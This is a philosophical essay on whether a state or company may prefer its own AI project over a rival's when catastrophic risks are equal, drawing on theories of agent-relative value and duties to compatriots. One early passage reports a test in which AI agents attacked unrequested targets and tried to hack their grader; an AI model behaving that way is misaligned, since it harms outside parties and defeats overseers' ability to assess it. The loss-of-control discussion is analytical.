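# Partiality toward one's own nation or company in ranking AI catastrophes

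## What is left to compare when risk and responsibility are set aside?

Partiality means giving extra weight to people, groups or projects because they are one's own. Parents show it toward their children and citizens toward their country, and most people think at least some of it is permissible. Advanced AI is an odd case, because a handful of companies, backed by two rival governments, are building systems that might do catastrophic harm, and the harm could reach everyone on Earth no matter who caused it. A government may still prefer that its own side take the risk. But it may also feel that a disaster of its own making would be worse than the same disaster made abroad. Whether either attitude makes sense depends on what the government is comparing, and people arguing about an "AI race" tend to compare several things at once.

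### The parties and what they are building

In late 2026 the leading developers are American. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has far more developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, a food-delivery company and dozens of others. They trail the American companies, possibly by up to nine months according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The two governments are both competing and negotiating. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but warned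 against illusions about the two countries' differences (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

These parties use several names for what they want to build. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls it powerful AI. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do working remotely at a computer, and can work by itself on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies at once, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

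Such a system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In the summer of 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task, and they tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage.

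Loss of control is a catastrophe, possibly as severe as human extinction, in which an AI system pursues aims that no human group chose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) focuses on control itself, describing AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Misalignment makes this more likely, but the two are distinct, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) stresses that humans could lose control by many other routes. This matters for partiality because a system outside anyone's control is also outside its builder's control, so the builder's country gets nothing from having built it.

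Entrenched rule is a different kind of bad outcome, in which people survive but whoever controls the AI holds power that others cannot undo. Americans who worry about it are usually thinking of the Chinese government. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the danger also exists at home, because a system strong enough to give a state a decisive advantage over its enemies would give the people who control it unprecedented power over their fellow citizens. They doubt that democratic checks and balances would survive.

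### The two-project case

Suppose two rival states, or two rival companies, each have an AI project, and exactly one of the projects will go ahead. Each has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of success. Call this the two-project case. Success here means only that the project builds powerful AI that does what its controllers intend. That may or may not be good for others, since the controllers could use the AI to entrench their rule. The projects pose equal risk in the strict sense that each has the same probability of doing the same harm to the same people.

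The 10% figure is made up. Bengio and colleagues report that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly, and nobody has shown that American and Chinese projects are equally dangerous. The choice people face in practice is also different, according to one participant in the forum discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, USG the US government, and AGI artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people in all areas). The participant observed that the usual choice is between an American system that China matches 6 to 12 months later and one that China matches 3 to 6 months later, and that hardly anyone has to choose between an American system and a Chinese one. Racing may itself add to the danger, since competition pushes developers to build systems before they can adequately control them, as Katzke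 and Futerman argue.

The two-project case is designed to leave all this out and keep the risks equal. If the projects differed in safety or timing, anyone who preferred their own could attribute the preference to that difference.

### Worse because we did it, better because it is ours

An official looking at the two-project case might think that if our system kills everyone, we will have killed everyone, and that this is worse than dying at someone else's hands. An official who thinks this ranks their own project's catastrophe lower because they would be its author, and so has a reason for restraint. The same official might also think that if somebody has to take this gamble, it had better be us. Out of attachment to their own project, they would then rank it higher and favor going ahead. Both motives seem to be present in the dilemma that Amodei says he and his co-founders have faced since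 Anthropic began: building the technology too fast is reckless, but not building it may simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

These attitudes are compatible, though they sound contradictory. The thought about authorship compares two catastrophes, while the thought about going ahead compares two gambles that could each end in catastrophe or success.

Take the catastrophes alone. If everyone dies either way, nobody is left to live under American or Chinese institutions, and it is hard to see what would make one extinction worse than the other for those who suffer it. Suppose, then, that they are equally bad. The gambles can still differ. The value of each is 10% of the value of extinction plus 90% of the value of that project's success. The extinction term is the same in both and cancels, which leaves

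value of own gamble − value of rival's gamble = 0.9 × (value of own success − value of rival's success).

A state that accepts this can say without contradiction that the two catastrophes are equally bad and that it strongly prefers to run the risk itself, because its preference comes entirely from the 90% of cases in which nothing goes wrong.

To illustrate the effect of authorship with made-up numbers, suppose a state values extinction at 0, its own success at 100 and its rival's success at 80, and each project has a 10% chance of causing extinction. The state's own gamble is then worth 90 and the rival's 72. If being the author makes the state's own extinction event much worse in its eyes, at −50, its own gamble is still worth 85, and it still prefers to go ahead. Authorship would have to make the catastrophe more than 180 points worse to reverse that preference, which is almost twice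 the distance between extinction and the state's own success. So a government can sincerely believe that its own catastrophe would be the worse one and still want its own project to be the one that runs. Evidence that it holds one view is therefore weak evidence about whether it holds the other. The risks here are equal, so how much additional risk the gap between the two successes could justify is a separate calculation.

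The cancellation depends on everyone dying. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that an irreversible loss of control might leave humanity alive but marginal indefinitely. Survivors could then have something to compare if the system's behaviour still showed the influence of the people who trained it. The cancellation fails completely under entrenched rule, because who rules largely determines how good or bad that outcome is for a given person. Two such outcomes with different rulers would not harm the same people in the same way.

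### Reasons an outsider could share

People can value their own side's success above a rival's for partial or impartial reasons. "It is ours" is a partial reason. "We are safer" and "our institutions are better by a standard anyone could accept" are impartial reasons, which someone from neither side could also hold. Someone from neither country started the forum discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* to ask why a foreigner should cheer for the American project. The discussion is a useful test because "it is ours" could not answer that question, so the replies had to appeal to something else.

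Many of them appealed to safety: the United States and Britain have more researchers working on the dangers of very advanced AI, and Chinese censorship would make it harder for the world to learn of early warning signs or reckless decisions. These are reasons to think the Chinese project is more likely to end in catastrophe, but the two-project case assumes that the risks are equal. The arguments may well be true of the actual world, although another participant pointed to evidence that AI safety is discussed in China, sometimes including the risk of extinction. If they are true, they are objections to the assumption of equal risk, and they don't support favouring one's own side once that assumption holds.

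Other replies concerned what a government would do with a system that worked. They argued that the United States has courts, a free press and elections, so a leader who tried to use AI to seize power would meet more resistance, and voters could change course every few years. Assuming equal risk does not affect this argument, which is about the 90% of cases in which the system works. One participant explicitly separated whether a country's laboratories are likely to produce an aligned system from what its leaders would do with one. Some considerations, such as checks and balances, bear on both questions. Checks and balances might lead to better safety regulation, but that benefit is excluded when risk is assumed equal. The comparison can still include their potential to stop a successful project from turning into entrenched rule.

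Impartial reasons can turn out to favour the rival. One participant expected a Chinese system to share its wealth more equally than an American one, and thought this mattered far more than free speech. Others disagreed. Anyone who defends a preference on impartial grounds has to have that argument and accept that they might lose it. There can also be few impartial reasons to prefer either side. Between two American companies, most of the institutional case disappears because both answer to the same courts and voters.

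In practice, people rarely separate the two kinds of reason. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people still believe that China is catching up. Qian concludes that the worry has more to do with psychology than with capabilities. If a preference came partly from partiality, we would expect it to barely respond to evidence about the rival. But fear of a rival produces much the same pattern, so this observation does not show which is the cause.

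### Without authorship

Setting responsibility aside means giving no weight to who caused the catastrophe. Guilt, blame and liability no longer count, and neither does the moral distinction between killing people and failing to prevent someone else from killing them. That distinction might otherwise give a state reason to let its rival take the risk, solely to avoid doing the killing itself. Without these considerations, the obvious reason for ranking one's own extinction event as worse than a rival's is gone.

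Setting responsibility aside is artificial, since a state that launches a project does cause what follows. But responsibility for harm counts mainly against one's own project, so leaving it out makes partiality easiest to defend. If a preference for one's own side cannot be justified even then, it will not be easier to justify once responsibility is counted.

The remaining considerations are ties to a project or an outcome other than having caused the harm. The three serious candidates are agent-relative value, special obligations to citizens, and the claim that whose values prevail matters more than who causes the harm.

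The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains agent-relative value with a telephone call. Suppose a woman has reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. If all that counts is that somebody will be happier, she has just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy it equally. The happiness then has agent-neutral value, meaning that it gives everyone the same reason to want it. If it counts that the person is *her* friend, the happiness also has agent-relative value, which is value from her standpoint because of her relation to it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel's test is whether the general form of the reason must refer to the person who has it. "That I would have killed them" does refer to that person, so setting aside who did the killing removes one agent-relative consideration. Theories of agent-relative value differ on whether any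 others apply to an extinction that is identical in every other respect.

A special obligation is a duty owed to particular people because of a relationship or role. Someone who promises to help a neighbour move house owes that help to the neighbour, not to the rest of the street. Such duties supply agent-relative reasons, but not every agent-relative reason is a duty to somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Philip Pettit, who lists a person's own interest alongside his promises and the advantage of his children. A state could say that it owes its citizens protection it does not owe foreigners. In the two-project case, however, the same citizens die with the same probability whichever project runs. The obligation could therefore favour the state's own project only because of what happens to those citizens when a project succeeds.

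The claim about whose values prevail is also a claim about success, and it has a partial and an impartial version. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, quotes the former US senator Kyrsten Sinema, who wanted to ensure that "American values are the values of the world". Anthropic has written that democracies, rather than authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. A Brazilian or a Kenyan could adopt Anthropic's position as it stands, but would need a further argument to adopt Sinema's. Drexel argues in both ways. He objects to surveillance and the suppression of dissent on grounds anyone could accept, and he also urges the United States to further American values. He warns, however, that American AI may in practice erode those values. If he is right, people who back the American project for the sake of individual freedom have less reason to do so, unlike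 those who back it because it is American.

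## Can the same catastrophe be worse from one agent's standpoint than from another's?

Someone who thinks their own country's extinction event would be worse than a rival's, without thinking it worse for the world, is making a claim about agent-relative value. Philosophers have argued for more than forty years about whether outcomes can have this kind of value, mostly using cases about single murders and broken legs.

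### One ranking for each agent

The idea grew out of a difficulty for consequentialism, the view that people should always do whatever leads to the best outcome. Most people think it wrong to commit a murder even to prevent two others. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, shows why a single ranking of outcomes cannot accommodate this. Suppose Franz could stop Hans and Jens from each committing a murder, but only by committing one himself. Write f, h and j for how bad each man's murder is. If Franz must refrain, his murder has to be worse than the other two together:

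f > h + j

But Franz is nobody special. If Hans could prevent the other two murders by committing one, he should refrain as well:

h > f + j

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves 0 > 2j, which would make Jens's murder a good thing.

In *Rights and Agency* (1982), the economist Amartya Sen explored solving this problem by giving each person their own ranking of outcomes. Suppose Franz assigns −10 to a murder he commits and −1 to a murder anyone else commits, and Hans and Jens do likewise. An onlooker who commits none of the murders assigns −1 to each. If Franz commits one murder, the outcome is worth −10 to him and −1 to the onlooker. If Hans and Jens commit one each, it is worth −2 to both Franz and the onlooker. So the onlooker should hope that Franz kills, even though Franz should not. If everyone must bring about the outcome that ranks highest for them, all three men must refrain,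 as an ordinary duty not to murder would require. Because the extra weight on his own murder is finite, Franz should still kill to prevent a million murders, which many people also believe. The method works only if descriptions of outcomes include who did what, because counting only the dead would give Franz and the onlooker the same ranking.

Regan (1983) reports in *Against Evaluator Relativity* that Sen compared judging an outcome from different positions to looking at a mountain. Mount Everest can be beautiful from five miles to the south and not beautiful from five miles to the east, and both judgments can be objectively correct. In *Evaluator Relativity and Consequential Evaluation* (1983), Sen asked why Othello's killing of Desdemona should have the same moral value from Othello's position as from an uninvolved person's. He held that differences between positions are consistent with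 objective moral values. Anyone can work out how the killing ranks from Othello's position, and the correct answer is the same for everyone.

Othello's position is special because he did the killing, but a person's position can also depend on their ties to the victim. In Regan's example, Jones thinks it is terrible that his son Tommy has broken his leg, while his neighbour Smith thinks it is a pity. In the two-project case, both catastrophes kill the same people, so only a tie to the act could make one worse than the other.

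### Nagel's alternative

Thomas Nagel explains the duty not to harm without giving each person a separate ranking of outcomes. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagines that a car crash has left your passengers badly injured. In the only house nearby, you find an old woman and her small grandchild. She has a car, but she is frightened of you and locks herself in the bathroom. She might tell you where the keys are if you twisted the child's arm outside the door. Nagel grants that the outcome would be better if you did, but he thinks you seem to have a powerful reason not to, because you would be aiming at a harm. If the child's arm stopped hurting, you would have to twist harder. You would be guided by the pain, when it ought to repel you. Harm that you merely foresee does not guide you in this way.

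A project that risks losing control of its AI system does not aim at anyone's death. If the danger disappeared, its leaders would be relieved and carry on as before. So the special reason Nagel describes does not apply to the catastrophe in the two-project case, and the ordinary reason against endangering people counts equally against both projects. It also does not matter here whether a state takes the risk itself or lets its rival take it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) stress that Nagel's constraint is on intending harm, whether by doing it or by permitting it. A state that steps back need not intend the deaths either. A government that built AI to subjugate another people would be different, because the harm would be part of its plan.

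Other accounts of the duty not to harm do cover reckless killing, and they could have the same structure as Nagel's answer. In *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, Thomas (1997) asks whether two people could agree on the values in a situation and still reach different conclusions about what they ought to do, even though people's reasons depend on the values they see. Thomas agrees with Nagel that duties not to harm are linked to the relation between agent and victim. If that relation can supply a reason by itself, an American official and a Swiss one could agree that the two extinctions are equally bad, and the American could still have a reason to stop the American project that the Swiss official lacks.

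### Why act on your own ranking?

Regan's article is a direct reply to Sen. Regan first rejects the objection that private rankings break the rule that moral principles must apply to everyone. If Jones should help his son Tommy and Smith should help his son John, both follow the principle "help your own child". An arbitrary assignment would break the rule, for example if Jones had to value wilderness and Smith energy-intensive activities for no reason to do with either of them. A state that claims a special reason because a project is its own must therefore allow its rival the same kind of reason.

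Regan's serious objections start with the comparison to Everest. The mountain looks different from the south because a different pattern of light reaches the eye, but nothing comparable explains how Jones and Smith could both be right about Tommy's leg. They are looking at the same broken leg, which Jones describes as "my son's" and Smith as "somebody else's son's". The closest Regan can come to making sense of the idea that both are right is that Jones ought to *care* more about the leg than Smith does, which he thinks is a different claim.

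Even if private rankings exist, Jones can see that the accident is terrible from his position as Tommy's father and not so terrible from Smith's. Regan asks why Jones should act on the first ranking. If Jones answers "Because it is my point of view," he only reports that he is Tommy's father, and does not explain why that ranking should guide him. An American official who accepts Sen's scheme can likewise see that the American catastrophe is worse from Washington's standpoint and the Chinese one worse from Beijing's, and needs a further reason to act on Washington's ranking. Regan admits that this argument is weaker than his others and might seem to beg the question. A defender of Sen could answer that the theory was only meant to provide reasons for particular people. But that is a large concession, because consequentialists wanted the value of outcomes to explain what people should do,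 and here the explanation depends on an extra rule about whose ranking to use.

Ranking outcomes from the agent's own standpoint also creates a practical problem for advice. If Jones asks Smith which child to help, Smith's ranking requires him to recommend his own son, although he knows that Jones ought to help Tommy. In the two-project case, if authorship were the only difference between the projects, American and Chinese officials would each rank the other country's gamble above their own, with the odd result that each would have reason to urge the other to go first. Actual governments compete to be ahead, so something else outweighs any reluctance they feel about authorship.

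Regan acknowledges that adding a separate duty of honesty could stop the bad advice. But people influence each other in many other ways, and each would often have reason to steer the other into acting wrongly. Regan also thinks private rankings misdescribe ordinary partiality. Parents who favour their own children usually admit that a benefit to the neighbour's child would be just as good, but feel entitled to help their own.

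### What "worse relative to us" could mean

More basically, Schroeder doubts that anyone has explained what "good relative to" means. A philosopher could introduce it as whatever relation makes the theory work, as physicists can with electrons, but then the word "good" would contribute nothing. To show this, Schroeder invents "Agent-Relative Orangeology", a theory on which everyone should bring about whatever is most *orange* relative to them. Nobody finds this theory compelling, but if "good relative to" is only a theoretical posit, the two theories differ only in their choice of word.

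The obvious translations of "good relative to Franz" fail. It cannot mean "good for Franz", since keeping a promise or caring for a relative may leave Franz worse off and still be what he ought to do. It cannot mean that the outcome seems better to Franz, because then he would have a duty not to murder only if he were wrong about which outcome is better. Perhaps the meaning of "worse" depends on the speaker, as the meaning of "I" does, so that Franz and Hans both speak truly when each says his own murders are worse. But then Franz would have to say that Hans is right to call Hans's murders worse and also that they are not worse, which is a strange thing to say about murder, even though the same pattern is unobjectionable with "I am in Boston".

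Shifting the meaning also undermines the main attraction of consequentialism, the idea that doing what is best is always permissible. In *Not So Promising After All*, Schroeder (2006) argues against the philosopher Douglas Portmore, who had claimed that private rankings preserve this attraction. If "best" means best relative to the speaker, an American who says that everyone may do what is best means that China may do what is best relative to America. Under Sen's kind of theory, however, China should do what is best relative to China. These claims agree only where the American and Chinese rankings agree, and private rankings were meant to differ.

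Portmore and others give an answer similar to the idea Regan set aside. They say an outcome is better relative to Jones if it is fitting for Jones to prefer it, and better without qualification if it is fitting for everyone to prefer it. This at least gives the two kinds of value something in common. Schroeder replies that this answer leads to a contradiction in Franz's case. One murder is better than two, so it must be fitting for everyone, including Franz, to prefer that he commit the one. But if he has a duty not to murder, it must be fitting for him to prefer the opposite.

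The contradiction arises because one outcome is better for the world. Neither of two identical extinctions is better, so a state that judged its own to be worse would only be breaking a tie. The answer Schroeder rejects for murder may therefore work here, depending on what "equally bad" means. If it means only that it is not fitting for everyone to prefer the same outcome, Americans could fittingly dread the American catastrophe more, and the Chinese could fittingly dread theirs more. If it means that everyone ought to be indifferent, the contradiction returns.

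*Good, Good For, and Good Relative To* instead treats an outcome as good relative to someone when it is good from their perspective, and their favorable and unfavorable attitudes determine that perspective. This makes the phrase "good relative to" intelligible but weakens the claim about authorship. A government that did not care whether it had caused a catastrophe would be making no mistake, because its indifference would determine how the catastrophe ranked from its standpoint.

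Some philosophers think it was a mistake to explain duties not to harm by ranking outcomes. Korsgaard (1993) blames the assumption, inherited from utilitarianism, that the business of morality is to bring something about. *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* argues that anyone who grounds all reasons in value has to give up duties not to harm altogether. If either is right, the official who feels that "we would have killed everyone" has noticed a reason against doing something and misdescribed it as a fact about which outcome is worse. This reading seems better because it preserves the official's reluctance, which is hard to dismiss, and avoids having to explain how two extinctions with the same victims could differ in badness.

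### Clean hands

A critic might call the reluctance vain. If everyone is going to die, wanting someone else to be the killer looks like concern for a reputation that nobody will survive to judge. Bernard Williams considered a charge of this kind in *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976). He had earlier imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George turns it down, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian will probably tell George to take the job, and may accuse him, if he refuses, of caring more about his own purity than about the people the weapons would kill.

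Williams thinks the accusation of self-indulgence is sometimes fair, because a person can care less about others than about being the sort of person who cares about others. But this depends on the person's motive, which an outsider cannot infer from a refusal to do something terrible. George may be thinking about the weapons and what they do to people, not about himself.

This defends a government that refuses to run a 10% risk of killing everyone because of what the risk means for the people exposed to it. It gives much less support to a government that compares two extinctions and prefers the one caused by a foreign actor. The same people suffer the same deaths in both cases, so concern for them cannot explain the preference. The government can only be concerned with its own role, which is the attitude Williams agrees is self-indulgent. Even so, a preference can be self-regarding without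 being irrational, and most people would probably rather die in an accident that a stranger caused than in one they caused themselves.

### Catastrophes that belong to bystanders

Most Americans and most Chinese people play no part in building advanced AI. An American nurse might still feel that an extinction caused by American AI would be *ours* in a way that one caused by Chinese AI would not. If she is right, perhaps a catastrophe can belong to someone through membership in a nation alone, and agent-relative value could then apply even to people who did nothing to cause the catastrophe.

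The German philosopher Karl Jaspers discussed this kind of membership in *The Question of German Guilt* (1946), which distinguishes four kinds of guilt. Criminal guilt belongs to people who broke the law, and courts judge it. Moral guilt belongs to individuals for what they did, even under orders, and they answer for it to their own conscience. Political guilt belongs to all the citizens of a state for what the state does, because everyone shares responsibility for how they are governed. All of them, including those who opposed the government, are liable to pay reparations or lose political power. Metaphysical guilt comes from a solidarity among all human beings. Someone who stands by while others are murdered, and survives, may bear it even if they could have done nothing to help. Jaspers thought that only God could judge it.

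The kind of guilt relevant to the nurse is political. Jaspers would hold her liable for what her government did but not morally guilty, since he did not think a whole people could be morally guilty in the way one person can. She would also bear what he calls metaphysical guilt, but that rests on her being human, so it would apply equally to a Chinese catastrophe and gives her no special connection to an American one.

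Hannah Arendt distinguished guilt from responsibility more sharply in *Collective Responsibility* (1968). She held that guilt is always personal, and that saying everyone is guilty only helps the people who really are. Responsibility can be collective when belonging to a group makes a person answerable for something they did not do, and they cannot leave that group by a voluntary act. Governments inherit responsibility for their predecessors' deeds in this way, and citizens share in it. Arendt contrasted such groups with business partnerships, which a partner can dissolve at will. By that standard, the nurse is responsible for her country's conduct in a way that an AI company's employee is not for the company's, since the employee can resign. An engineer who helped train the system would still be answerable for their own part in it.

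Jaspers and Arendt make it plausible that a catastrophe can be ours even though I did nothing to cause it, but both begin with something the group did. The nurse answers for an American catastrophe because the American state or an American company caused it, and she shares the responsibility as a member of the group. If we give no weight to who caused the harm, she has no responsibility to share. Her tie to the American catastrophe is then no closer than her tie to the Chinese one, since she is a victim of both.

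Her influence is still a relevant difference. She can vote in American elections but not in Chinese ones, and Jaspers's idea that citizens share responsibility for how they are governed gives her a reason to pay closer attention to American projects. But that reason concerns where her efforts will do some good, and it would hold even if she thought the two catastrophes equally bad.

### When nobody is left to answer

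Extinction also raises a problem for the idea that people bear responsibility as members of a group. Reparations need someone to pay them and someone to receive them, and an earlier government's misdeeds need a later government to take them on. After extinction, the kinds of responsibility that Jaspers called political and Arendt called collective would not apply to anyone. Even metaphysical guilt, as Jaspers described it, falls on people who have survived others.

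Extinction would not absolve the people who caused it. A murderer who kills the only witness and then himself has still committed murder. Likewise, a government that recklessly ran a project that killed everyone would still have acted wrongly, although nobody would be left to say so, and people deciding beforehand can take that into account. Extinction does remove liability, which was the nurse's connection to the catastrophe. The wrongdoing stays with the people who did it, but setting causation aside excludes that from the comparison too.

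More of the membership view holds if people survive the catastrophe. After a loss of control that left humanity alive but powerless, or under entrenched rule, the victims might blame the country whose project was responsible, and its citizens might owe them something. An American could reasonably want to avoid inheriting that obligation. This would make an American catastrophe somewhat worse from an American standpoint, again because Americans would have caused it.

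### Which relation could favour one's own project?

Authorship, inherited liability and the duty not to harm all count against one's own project, if they count at all. Nobody thinks that killing everyone would be better because we did it. Someone who accepts that agents bear special responsibility for the catastrophes they cause, and still wants their own side to take the risk, therefore has an additional reason against it to outweigh. How strong that reason is remains a separate question, as does the problem, made famous by Derek Parfit, that arises when each side acts on its own ranking.

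If responsibility is set aside, a preference for one's own project must rest on one's relation to something other than the deaths. Nagel's account of personal aims suggests what that could be. Someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a reason to practise, although other people have little reason to care whether they succeed. Nagel thinks such aims give people some freedom to pursue their own lives even when this does less good overall. A nation might similarly defend wanting its language, way of life or ideals to shape what AI becomes, and outsiders could understand that reason without sharing it.

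But Nagel also thinks that some goods matter from every point of view, including relief from pain, health and life. If you have one dose of painkiller and a stranger is in much worse pain than you are, you should give it to the stranger. Since survival is one of these impersonal goods, a national ambition is most likely to count when the risks to life are equal. It is also unclear that a government has a pianist's freedom to pursue its own ambitions. Nagel has suggested giving much of the responsibility for impersonal goods to institutions like the state, partly so that individuals can get on with their own lives. A state that claimed the same freedom for itself would reverse that arrangement, at least if the impersonal goods include the interests of foreigners.

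The other possible relation is to the people who would benefit. The parents Regan describes help their own children without thinking that their children's happiness is worth more than that of the neighbours' children. An official could likewise accept that a Chinese success might do the world as much good as an American one and still prefer the American project because of what it would do for Americans. This avoids the puzzles about private rankings, since the benefits need not be worth more from any standpoint. But the argument works only if American citizens would do better under an American success and an official's relation to them is enough like a parent's to justify favouring them.

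## Do a state's obligations to its citizens favour its own project?

Most people think a government should put its own citizens first in some matters, such as pensions, health care and rescue from a war zone. If they are right, an official could prefer the national AI project for the sake of the people it would benefit. The comparison with parents is limited, though, because nearly all citizens are strangers to each other. Philosophers disagree about what could give compatriots a special claim, and their answers have different consequences for AI.

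### Why compatriots might come first

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, Robert Goodin (1988) thinks duties to compatriots are ordinary duties to human beings, divided up for convenience. He imagines a swimmer drowning off a crowded beach. If hundreds of people rushed in, they would get in each other's way and more of them might drown, so the lifeguard, whose job it is, has a special duty of rescue, although the swimmer's life matters just as much to everyone else. Hospitals assign each patient to a doctor for similar reasons, and Goodin thinks national borders assign each person to a state.

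Goodin bases this view on the observation that governments are often allowed to treat their own citizens worse than foreigners. They can conscript citizens, tax them when they live abroad, and let factory fumes damage their property. American law capped the liability of nuclear reactor operators at $560 million, but under international law the cap would not have limited what Canadians could recover after a meltdown in Detroit. If citizenship simply strengthened every duty, a government would have to be more careful about harming its own people than foreigners. These rules make more sense if the state is a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits, but such a club would have no reason to support citizens too disabled ever to contribute. On Goodin's model, the state must support them because they are assigned to it.

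The best objection, from the political philosopher David Miller, is that this assignment of responsibility is unfair because it leaves badly off people to look after each other while well-off people do the same. Goodin answers that this criticises existing borders, and that his model itself requires moving resources or redrawing boundaries when a state cannot do its job. That answer is consistent, but it makes the priority of compatriots fragile. Goodin himself concludes that in the present world it is often, perhaps ordinarily, wrong to put them first.

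Miller himself gives the nation more weight. In *On Nationality* (1995), he argues that national identity can properly be part of who a person is, that members of a nation owe each other more than they owe outsiders, and that nations have a good claim to govern themselves. In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (2005), he argues that an attachment can ground special duties if it is valuable in itself and does not fundamentally rest on injustice. A nation can meet both conditions, but a racist brotherhood would not. He adds that a shared identity helps people deliberate together and support one another through a welfare state.

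Critics reply that most compatriots never meet, and that much of what they believe about their common past is false. Miller's *In Defence of Nationality* accepts that national identities are partly mythical, but holds that large, anonymous societies need them to maintain solidarity. This may show only that believing in a special tie is useful. Critics also object that nationality is morally arbitrary because it is an accident of birth. In a reply to the philosopher Nils Holtug, which appears as Saylor Academy's *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, Miller says that calling nationality arbitrary begs the question, since the two sides disagree about whether it matters.

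Thomas Hurka looks for a tie that depends less on what people believe. In *The justification of national partiality* (1997), he asks whether favouring compatriots is more like favouring one's family, which most people approve of, or more like favouring one's race, which they condemn. He argues that people have reason to care specially about those with whom they share a history of doing good or of suffering. A couple may have nursed each other through illness, and citizens may have built courts and hospitals together. On his view, people do not gain a claim on each other by committing atrocities together. Hurka thinks the national tie is weaker than the family tie because compatriots interact much less closely than relatives do.

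His account has the awkward result that shared history will sometimes justify favouring a foreigner over a fellow citizen. A recent immigrant has little history with her new compatriots, while American and Chinese scientists who have spent years writing papers together may have a lot.

In *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997), Samuel Scheffler argued that valuing any relationship for its own sake partly means seeing the other person's needs as reasons to act that you would not otherwise have. Someone who claimed to value a friendship, but saw no more reason to help the friend than to help a stranger, would not really value it. Scheffler thinks people have special responsibilities wherever they have good reason to value a relationship, including relationships they never chose. One objection is that it is unfair to burden people with duties they did not agree to. Another, which seems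 more serious for AI, is that special duties give members of fortunate groups a further advantage over everyone else. Americans and Chinese already have governments with the power to shape AI, and Kenyans would lose out further if those governments gave their own citizens priority.

Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel base a state's special obligations to its citizens on its use of force, not on affection or history. Blake argues that when a state makes people obey its laws and pay its taxes, it interferes with their autonomy and so owes them a justification that even the worst off could accept. It does not owe foreigners the same justification, because it does not coerce them in the same way. Hoogvliet (2011), in *Patriotic Bias and Institutional Coercion*, an undergraduate thesis, defends this argument as an impartial basis for national priority, and rejects both the analogy between nation and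 family and the idea that nations are valuable in themselves. Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, adds that citizens are supposed to be joint authors of the laws they live under. He thinks people owe everyone relief from extreme suffering and protection of their basic rights, but owe economic equality only to those who share a state with them.

An obvious objection is that border guards coerce foreigners too. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of Pomona College course notes, raises another. Subjects of an authoritarian government are less responsible for its rules than citizens of a democracy are, so Nagel's argument seems to give them a weaker claim to equality. The notes call that result perverse. It would be especially unwelcome here because a government could reduce what it owes its people by giving them less say.

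### When everyone dies

None of these accounts gives a government a reason to prefer its own project as a way to spare its citizens from extinction, because in the two-project case both projects pose the same danger to them. Extinction from either project would also destroy the nation, so this holds even if the nation has a value of its own, as someone who follows Miller might add.

The obligation still gives the government a reason to avoid both catastrophes. The government controls its own project and has little control over the rival's, so its citizens can reasonably demand that it make its own project safer. They can also demand that it stop the project if stopping would make extinction less likely. But if the rival would then go ahead at the same risk, as the two-project case assumes, stopping would not save any of the citizens.

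Nagel counts relief from extreme suffering and protection of basic rights among the duties owed to everyone, and preventing extinction seems to belong with them. If so, an American official who followed him would have no special duty to Americans to prevent extinction, only the same duty that officials everywhere have. But no institution is responsible for carrying out that duty. *Reasonable impartiality and priority for compatriots* criticizes defenders of national priority for neglecting such unallocated duties concerning poverty and insecurity. Preventing extinction is an even clearer example, since no state can fully protect its own citizens while other states remain free to take the risk.

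### When the disaster stays at home

Other AI disasters would harm some countries more than others. Suppose a system escapes during testing and shuts down power stations and hospitals in the country that hosts it before engineers regain control. For illustration, say each project has a 10% chance of a disaster that kills a million people, 900,000 of them in the host country and 100,000 in the rival country. A government that hosts the project then exposes its citizens to 90,000 expected deaths, compared with 10,000 if the rival hosts it. The chance of disaster and the total number of deaths are the same in both cases, but the projects no longer pose equal risk in the strict sense because they endanger different people.

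Here the obligation to citizens counts against the government's own project. On Miller's, Hurka's and Scheffler's accounts, the government has a reason to prefer the option with 80,000 fewer expected deaths among its own people. It is a separate question whether the government may act on that reason by leaving foreigners to face the danger. Miller limits partiality to positive help and holds that the duty not to harm is owed equally to everyone.

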